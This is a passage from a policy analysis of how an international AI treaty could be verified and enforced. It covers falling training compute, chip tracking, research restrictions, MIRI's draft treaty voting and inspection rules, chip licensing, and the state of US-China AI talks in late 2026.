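|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14,500 | 7,250 | 3,600 |
| 3 times | 9,700 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 4,800 | 800 | 130 |
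| 60 times | 480 | 8 | Less than 1 |

At a threefold fall, the cluster becomes too small for satellites to detect reliably after about a year. The last row seems unlikely to be a lasting trend, but even one such year would make satellite detection unreliable.

Small clusters may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares its own measurements with an estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold in ten years. In its measurements, the gains depend heavily on the size of the run and could be as little as 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. But a run at the strictest proposed limit is a hundred million times larger, so a violator would probably get much more of the gain.

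A fall in the compute needed for a forbidden training run affects the three sub-problems differently. Inspectors at a monitored site already know where the chips are, and can have the power cut if they cannot tell what the chips are doing. Governments that lose track of new chips can halt production at the few factories that make them. Both steps are expensive, but they work however small the forbidden run becomes. There is no such last resort for a cluster that nobody has found. As the limit falls, inspectors have to search many more buildings, each with fewer signs to look for, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first.

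### If every new chip is tracked

Tracking every chip from the factory would make detection much easier, because hidden sites could no longer grow and governments would have to find only the chips that existed when tracking began. Barnett considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold, because the supply chain depends on so few companies. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The system would also have to cover China's emerging chip industry.

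The old chips would remain, however. At the 0.45% yearly replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite for one group of Nvidia chips, a hidden stock of 10,000 would lose about 45 a year. Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of an AI chip at only a few years, but that may reflect when owners replace chips more than when chips stop working. Failures may become more common with age, but a government could not rely on the stock wearing out.

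Meanwhile, better training methods would make the same chips more dangerous. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100s needs about nine and a half months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 32 days two years later. Tracking new chips limits the stock that inspectors must search for, which is a large gain, but the danger will still grow unless research into more efficient training also slows down. Tracking also works better the earlier it starts, since every untracked chip sold before an agreement adds to the stock that inspectors must find.

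### Research that leaves little trace

Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. Inspecting buildings is a poor way to enforce them, partly because the result of such research may be a few lines of code. Scher cites an earlier study in which Barnett found that about half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring only for clusters at least twice that size.

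Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters to test them, which helps inspectors. Scher therefore suggests reviewing the code of every sizeable training run on monitored chips for undeclared methods. A secret group could still invent something, but would risk discovery if it used the monitored clusters to develop the invention further. The check fails if the invention makes the group's own hidden cluster large enough for that work.

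This is one of 28 measures in Scher's June 2026 catalogue, which deliberately leaves open what research an agreement should ban. Three others would put inspectors, or their software, in direct contact with researchers:

- Interviewers would ask people with the relevant skills what they had worked on since the ban. Scher puts their number in the thousands or tens of thousands. The researcher's own government might supervise to prevent misconduct, but its presence would also discourage candour, as host officials do at chemical plants.
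- Auditors would work full time inside organisations likely to do banned research, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. They could follow a project from the start, but would see a great deal of unrelated and valuable work.
- AI software would screen an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible breaches. This exposes fewer secrets to people. However, inspectors would need proof that the software had seen all the code, and that nobody had fooled it.

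Scher also lists software that monitors researchers' work devices, secure offices without personal phones, official review of papers before publication, and lie detectors. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. If inspectors interviewed 20,000 researchers and wrongly suspected even 1% of them, 200 innocent people would face investigation after each round.

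Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or surveillance, and could suppress legitimate research through malice or poor design. The risk is greatest where the line between banned and permitted work is vague. Scher and colleagues would ban major improvements in training general-purpose models but allow research for particular uses, such as medicine. A more efficient training method may help with both kinds of work. Scientists unsure where the line falls may drop useful work or stop sharing it, and computer science depends heavily on open publication and public code. As a precedent, the United States used arms export rules until 1996 to hold back the wider development of encryption.

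A ban might achieve a lot even if it caught few people, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce the yearly gain from threefold to about 12%. The hundredfold fall would then take about 42 years instead of a little over four.

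That calculation assumes that people do the research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already accounts for much of the recent acceleration there. Interviews and employment records would reveal little about a project in which AI systems did most of the work. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer privacy objections than monitoring people, but inspectors would have to cover nearly every cluster able to run a capable model. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on just a few.

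## How proposed AI agreements would grant and enforce inspection

After investigators trace missing chips to a building, someone must decide whether inspectors may enter. One of the most detailed proposals for how to make that decision is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

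### A council of two

The draft sets four limits on computation:

- No training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ FLOP on training an existing model further.
- A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP must report it in advance and wait for approval.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility.

The first limit is strict enough that the developer of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, could not lawfully train it again, because the model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning takes little computation, which opens a loophole. The second limit narrows this loophole by letting the owner of a 10²⁶ FLOP model add at most a thousandth of the original computation.

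An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips and supervising facilities, and either Council member could veto its decisions. Other countries could join the agreement but would have no vote unless they gained a seat on the Council.

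### Twenty challenge inspections a year

Under Article X, any party with credible information about dangerous AI activity can request a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves it, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, compared with five days for an undeclared site under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During the 24 hours, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, whereas the Convention exempts people and their private cars. But the searches do not cover network cables, and someone could send out a one-terabyte model over a single 100-gigabit-per-second link in about 80 seconds.

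The host and the party that requested the inspection must both accept the inspectors. The technical body would help governments keep lists of approved inspectors, so a host could not stall by rejecting candidates one at a time during a crisis. Unlike the IAEA's Additional Protocol, Article X sets no deadline for objecting to an inspector.

Each party would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year on its territory. The cap protects hosts from harassment, but 20 inspections are few if the evidence is vague. If one of 50 equally suspicious buildings contains a hidden cluster, 20 inspections have a 40% chance of finding it. The cap applies to requests from all parties combined, so an ally of the suspect could try to use it up by requesting inspections of innocent sites.

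### When the suspect has a vote

The rule for approving an inspection exists in two versions. In the earlier one, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article III creates a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Each country has one vote, and none has a veto. Article X lets a majority of the council approve a challenge inspection. The November 2025 draft requires consensus instead.

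Eight of the council's 15 members would have to vote for an inspection, so an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against. When the IAEA's board found Iran in breach in June 2025, 19 of its 35 members voted in favour, or 54%. The same share of a 15-member council would be about eight votes, just enough to approve an inspection. Fewer governments would probably vote against the United States or China than against Iran, but neither country could block an inspection alone.

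If inspections required consensus, either the United States or China could block one. China would have to approve an inspection of a suspected hidden cluster on its territory, and the United States would have to approve one on its own. An innocent government might agree in order to clear its name, but a guilty one would agree only if refusing would be worse for it than being found out. Challenge inspections between the two leading AI powers would therefore depend on the consent of the inspected country, as the American visits to Dimona did. They could be imposed only on other countries, which have no vote.

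A consensus rule can also help limit training. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), both American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve a training run above 10²² FLOP, so either state can stop the other's run by withholding approval. The table shows how the consensus rule works at each step when the United States or China is the suspect.

| Step | Who decides | Can the suspect block it? |
|---|---|---|
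| Approving a declared run above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | No, and its rival can block the run |
| Watching by satellite and other intelligence | Each state for itself | No |
| Challenge inspection | The Council, by consensus | Yes |
| Finding of a violation | The Council, by consensus | Yes |
| Sanctions or force by one state | That state | No |
| Later review of the use of force | The Council, by consensus | No, but the state that used force can |

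The United States could thus watch China from space and impose sanctions or attack if it found credible evidence, but it could not inspect the suspected site first without Chinese consent. This gap is serious because an inspection could settle a doubt before either government turned to force.

Scher and colleagues chose the two-member Council because they think decision-making power should match the power states actually have in AI, and because they expect a small Council to be quicker. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, early international organisations required unanimity because governments believed that nobody could impose a decision on a state against its will.

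The two states could consent in advance, when they join. Each could allow the other a yearly quota of inspections without a vote, as in the missile treaties, though the quota would also have to cover undeclared sites. Alternatively, an inspection could go ahead unless both Council members objected. Russia and China accepted a similar default in the snapback rule, but it applied to Iran, not to them.

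### Deadlines, sanctions and force

Under Article XI, a party that suspects a breach notifies the accused party, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining party can ask the Council to help settle the matter or to order a challenge inspection.

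A party can request an inspection without going through this procedure. If it waits for the explanation first, the host may not have to admit inspectors until six days after the complaint, even if the Council approves the visit immediately. In six days, 5,000 H100s could finish a banned run. Scher and colleagues hope the process is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before acting alone, but the article gives the Council no deadline to rule.

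If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. Article XI does not match these penalties to particular breaches and, like IAEA safeguards, has no set penalty for turning inspectors away.

Protective Actions under Article XII include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Any party may take them without a prior vote if it has credible evidence that somebody inside or outside the agreement is breaking the limits in order to build superintelligence. They are meant as a last resort, after measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. But a party may skip those steps when time is short, as it may be when a large cluster can finish a banned run within hours.

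The attacker also needs evidence only of the training run, not of its purpose, because Article II treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. In theory, a company that trained an ordinary chatbot with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could expose its country to attack, although the attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

The draft requires the attacking state to publicly explain its purpose, name its targets and say when it will stop. The state may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the attack meets these conditions. The Council reviews each attack afterwards, but it could not condemn the United States or China without that country's own vote.

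Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which is a doubtful legal basis. Bethlehem (2012) quotes a British statement that some people limit this right to actual armed attacks, but that successive British governments have disagreed. Even a government that accepts self-defence against an imminent attack may not regard a training run as one.

States also can't easily create a new legal right to use force by treaty. In the 2016 article *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament*, Koplow considers whether a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons could let its own council authorise force. The obstacle is Article 103 of the UN Charter, which gives the Charter priority over other treaties. The parties to MIRI's draft could promise not to retaliate against each other, but the draft's Article XII also allows attacks on countries that never joined and so made no such promise.

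Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents. These show that governments will bomb a weapons programme they fear. But they are bad precedents for an inspection agreement, because inspectors lost access after both. A copied AI model could also survive even if strikes destroyed every chip that trained it.

### Leaving the agreement, and chips that stop

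Under Article XV, a party can withdraw after giving 12 months' notice. During that year, it must destroy its larger clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or place them under Council-approved control. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions if it appears to be building superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a million H100s would cost about $31 billion. A government that leaves an agreement because it wants to race to develop AI is unlikely to surrender its chips voluntarily. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the consequences.

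They therefore list stronger options left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would shut them down permanently. They could put important AI facilities in third countries, which could confiscate them. Or they could require every new AI chip to have a lock that needs regular approval from several governments.

With a lock of this kind, a chip would stop when its licence expired unless every required government had signed a new one. Longer licences would let an owner do much more computation before needing renewal. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP before expiry would take about 29,000 H100s with 24-hour licences, but only about 1,000 with 30-day licences.

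Licensing solves the voting problem because a government can impose the penalty just by withholding its signature. It also gives each government leverage over the others' economies. One could stop a rival's commercial AI services during a trade dispute, and the rival could do the same in return. Fear of retaliation might prevent this, but the country with more chips would have more to lose. The locks would not restrict chips already sold, and a determined state might break the locks on new ones.

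### Other ways to start an inspection

The Alva Myrdal Centre's design, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, would create a new organisation to monitor electricity use, chip exports, cloud computing and data that companies share voluntarily. An anomaly in these data would automatically trigger an inspection, without any government having to make an accusation. The need for an accusation is the main reason that no government has used the challenge inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could also request inspections, and inspectors would routinely visit the most important facilities.

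The organisation would still have to decide what counts as an anomaly. If it tested 1,000 large data centres every day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would send inspectors to a compliant site about once a day. A less sensitive threshold would miss more violations, and a violator who learned the threshold could stay below it. Much of the data would also come from the suspect's own power grid and companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work and propose no penalty for refusing entry.

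Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes five stages leading to inspection. Governments would begin with joint tests of advanced models, then develop their network of AI safety institutes, agree on safeguards at summits and start monitoring compliance. In the fifth stage, an International AI Agency would try out audits and inspections of data centres. A separate agreement on chips would provide the penalty by barring countries whose regulation the agency had not certified from importing the most advanced chips.

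Exporters could impose this penalty without the Security Council, and they would have few suppliers to coordinate. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item that nuclear suppliers control. But the penalty would barely threaten the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. It would also be a weaker threat to China, because Washington already restricts chip exports there. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and training methods may need far fewer chips by then.

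*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published in the legal journal Just Security on 18 November 2026, argues for constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". Independent auditors cannot punish anyone themselves, so the consequences of refusing an audit depend on whether a government or treaty body will act on the refusal, as the voluntary arrangements at American AI companies show.

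AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving inspectors much more direct control. They could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and prevent AI systems from starting training runs. They could also block the release of a model if further training had made it too capable. This would cover dangers that a limit on the size of a run misses, but it would require inspectors to judge a model's abilities.

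| Design | Who decides on an inspection | Who enters | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, consensus version | The United States and China together | Inspectors whom the host and the accuser accept | Penalties if both Council members agree, otherwise action by individual states |
| MIRI draft, majority version | Eight of 15 council members | Agency officials whom the host and the accuser accept | Dispute proceedings, then possible Protective Actions |
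| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | An automatic trigger, a state's request or a routine schedule | Staff of a new organisation | No penalty proposed |
| Belfield | An international agency, under safeguards agreed in advance | The agency's auditors, at first on trial | No imports of advanced chips |
| Chip licences | Each government that must sign | Nobody, unless a government makes entry a condition | The chips stop when the licence expires |

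### Secrets, and why better monitoring can backfire

All the designs that send people into data centres face the conflict between reassurance and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. Daley goes further and claims that solving one verification problem can worsen another, in a loop:

1. A government fears what its rival could learn from monitoring, so it limits access.
2. Limited access leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.
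3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof.
4. The stricter standard requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid.

Even narrow reports could reveal a lot. Successive totals of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also keep the data and analyse them years later with better AI. This is a drawback of storing evidence for later re-examination, since better methods would help spies as well as inspectors.

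For the third step, Daley points to the debate over a complete nuclear test ban. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew then how practical this was. Opponents of the ban relied on the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with every imaginable way to hide a training run.

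MIRI's draft is especially exposed to this problem. Under Article X, inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces. A French company that reported a training run would therefore be informing both governments. Scher and colleagues would protect sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, by using more automated checks and admitting fewer foreigners, but a government could most easily hide a forbidden run in those same facilities.

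Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment would separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the equipment had collected. Daley also wants American and Chinese specialists to test such systems together before their governments take fixed positions. Daley expects these steps to slow the loop but not end it, and considers filtering unproven against a hostile state.

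The loop is plausible but not inevitable. If a new method gives the same assurance while revealing less, the first government has less reason to limit access, which weakens each later step in the loop. Network taps that let an owner confirm that only hashes are leaving would do this. But a more powerful sensor that reveals more of everything could well make an agreement harder to reach.

### Unequal power

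A government that joins an inspection agreement consents to the limits on its sovereignty, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Under MIRI's draft, governments would have little real choice about joining, because countries that stayed out would lose the right to own large AI clusters and could face attack. Taiwan is a harder case still, because it produces most of the world's AI chips and China, which claims the island, would have a veto over the body supervising Taiwan's factories. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's arrangement, in which Taiwan accepts inspectors through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

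The United States and China could also abuse the system by ordering inspections of a competitor in Europe or India while blocking any at home. The Council may invite other countries to its discussions, but it chooses which ones, and they cannot vote. A majority vote in a council of 15 would protect smaller countries better, but the United States and China might not join a system in which they could be outvoted.

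The inspectorate might become too powerful, because it would know where the world's AI chips are and which researchers to watch. The draft limits the inspectorate's head to two four-year terms and lets the Council dismiss the head earlier. The head can change the training limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. These rules would do a lot to restrain the inspectorate, mainly by giving power to the US and Chinese governments.

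Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement could lead to repression, but they argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence. This argument will convince readers who expect superintelligence soon, but for other readers, the draft would definitely increase surveillance to protect against a danger they consider uncertain.

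### Escalation between nuclear powers

An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, would be an attack by one nuclear power on another's territory. The draft argues that governments would act against a rogue superintelligence project even without an agreement, and that agreed rules would make their actions narrower and more predictable. Some strategists already expect a standoff of this kind. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI.

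Rules may help if they persuade a government to try sanctions first or to limit its targets. But a peacetime promise not to retaliate is weak protection once missiles have landed. The attacked government might not believe that the attack was limited. It might also say, truthfully or not, that the training run was lawful, and the consensus rule could prevent inspectors from checking. Fujimoto and Benz also warn that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that experts could check independently under nuclear arms control treaties. A state might therefore go to war over evidence that other governments could not confirm.

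### The state that expects to win

None of these designs gives a state a reason to join if it expects a lasting lead. Daley therefore assumes a world in which neither side is confident that a lead would last, and adds that a state afraid of falling behind might welcome monitoring.

One reply is that nobody wins the race if the result is uncontrollable. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, argues that a nuclear bomb gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner along with everyone else. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

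Whether restraint is rational for a government depends on how likely it thinks it is to win the race and how likely it thinks the race is to end in catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that it values lasting dominance at 100, its rival's dominance at −100, a catastrophe at −1,000 and mutual restraint at 0. If it expects a 60% chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, racing is the better choice only when it puts the chance of catastrophe below about 2%. If it expects a 90% chance of winning, that threshold rises to about 7%. A government that is ahead will therefore accept more risk, but it will still prefer restraint if it thinks catastrophe is likely enough, and better inspection cannot create that belief.

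### Where American and Chinese talks stand

As of December 2026, the United States and China are discussing AI risks but have not announced any limit on training. They agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials said the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If talks alone can provide intelligence, Beijing has good reason to worry about what inspectors would learn.

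The first session took place in September alongside trade negotiations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. At the time, President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

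Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that their summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). They planned another round of talks for November, according to a Reuters report quoted in *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (Slashdot, 2026).

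The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that commitment.

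None of these reported commitments includes verification, and no published text from the talks appears to mention it. An incident channel relies on each government to report its own problems, so it needs no inspectors. The channel resembles an early stage in MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, in which senior officials set up secure communications and tell each other about major training runs. Joint tests of verification methods come later.

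IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue to begin preparing verification measures with China. In one precedent, an international group of scientists developed and tested much of the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban before governments agreed to the treaty, though Daley notes that the work took two decades.
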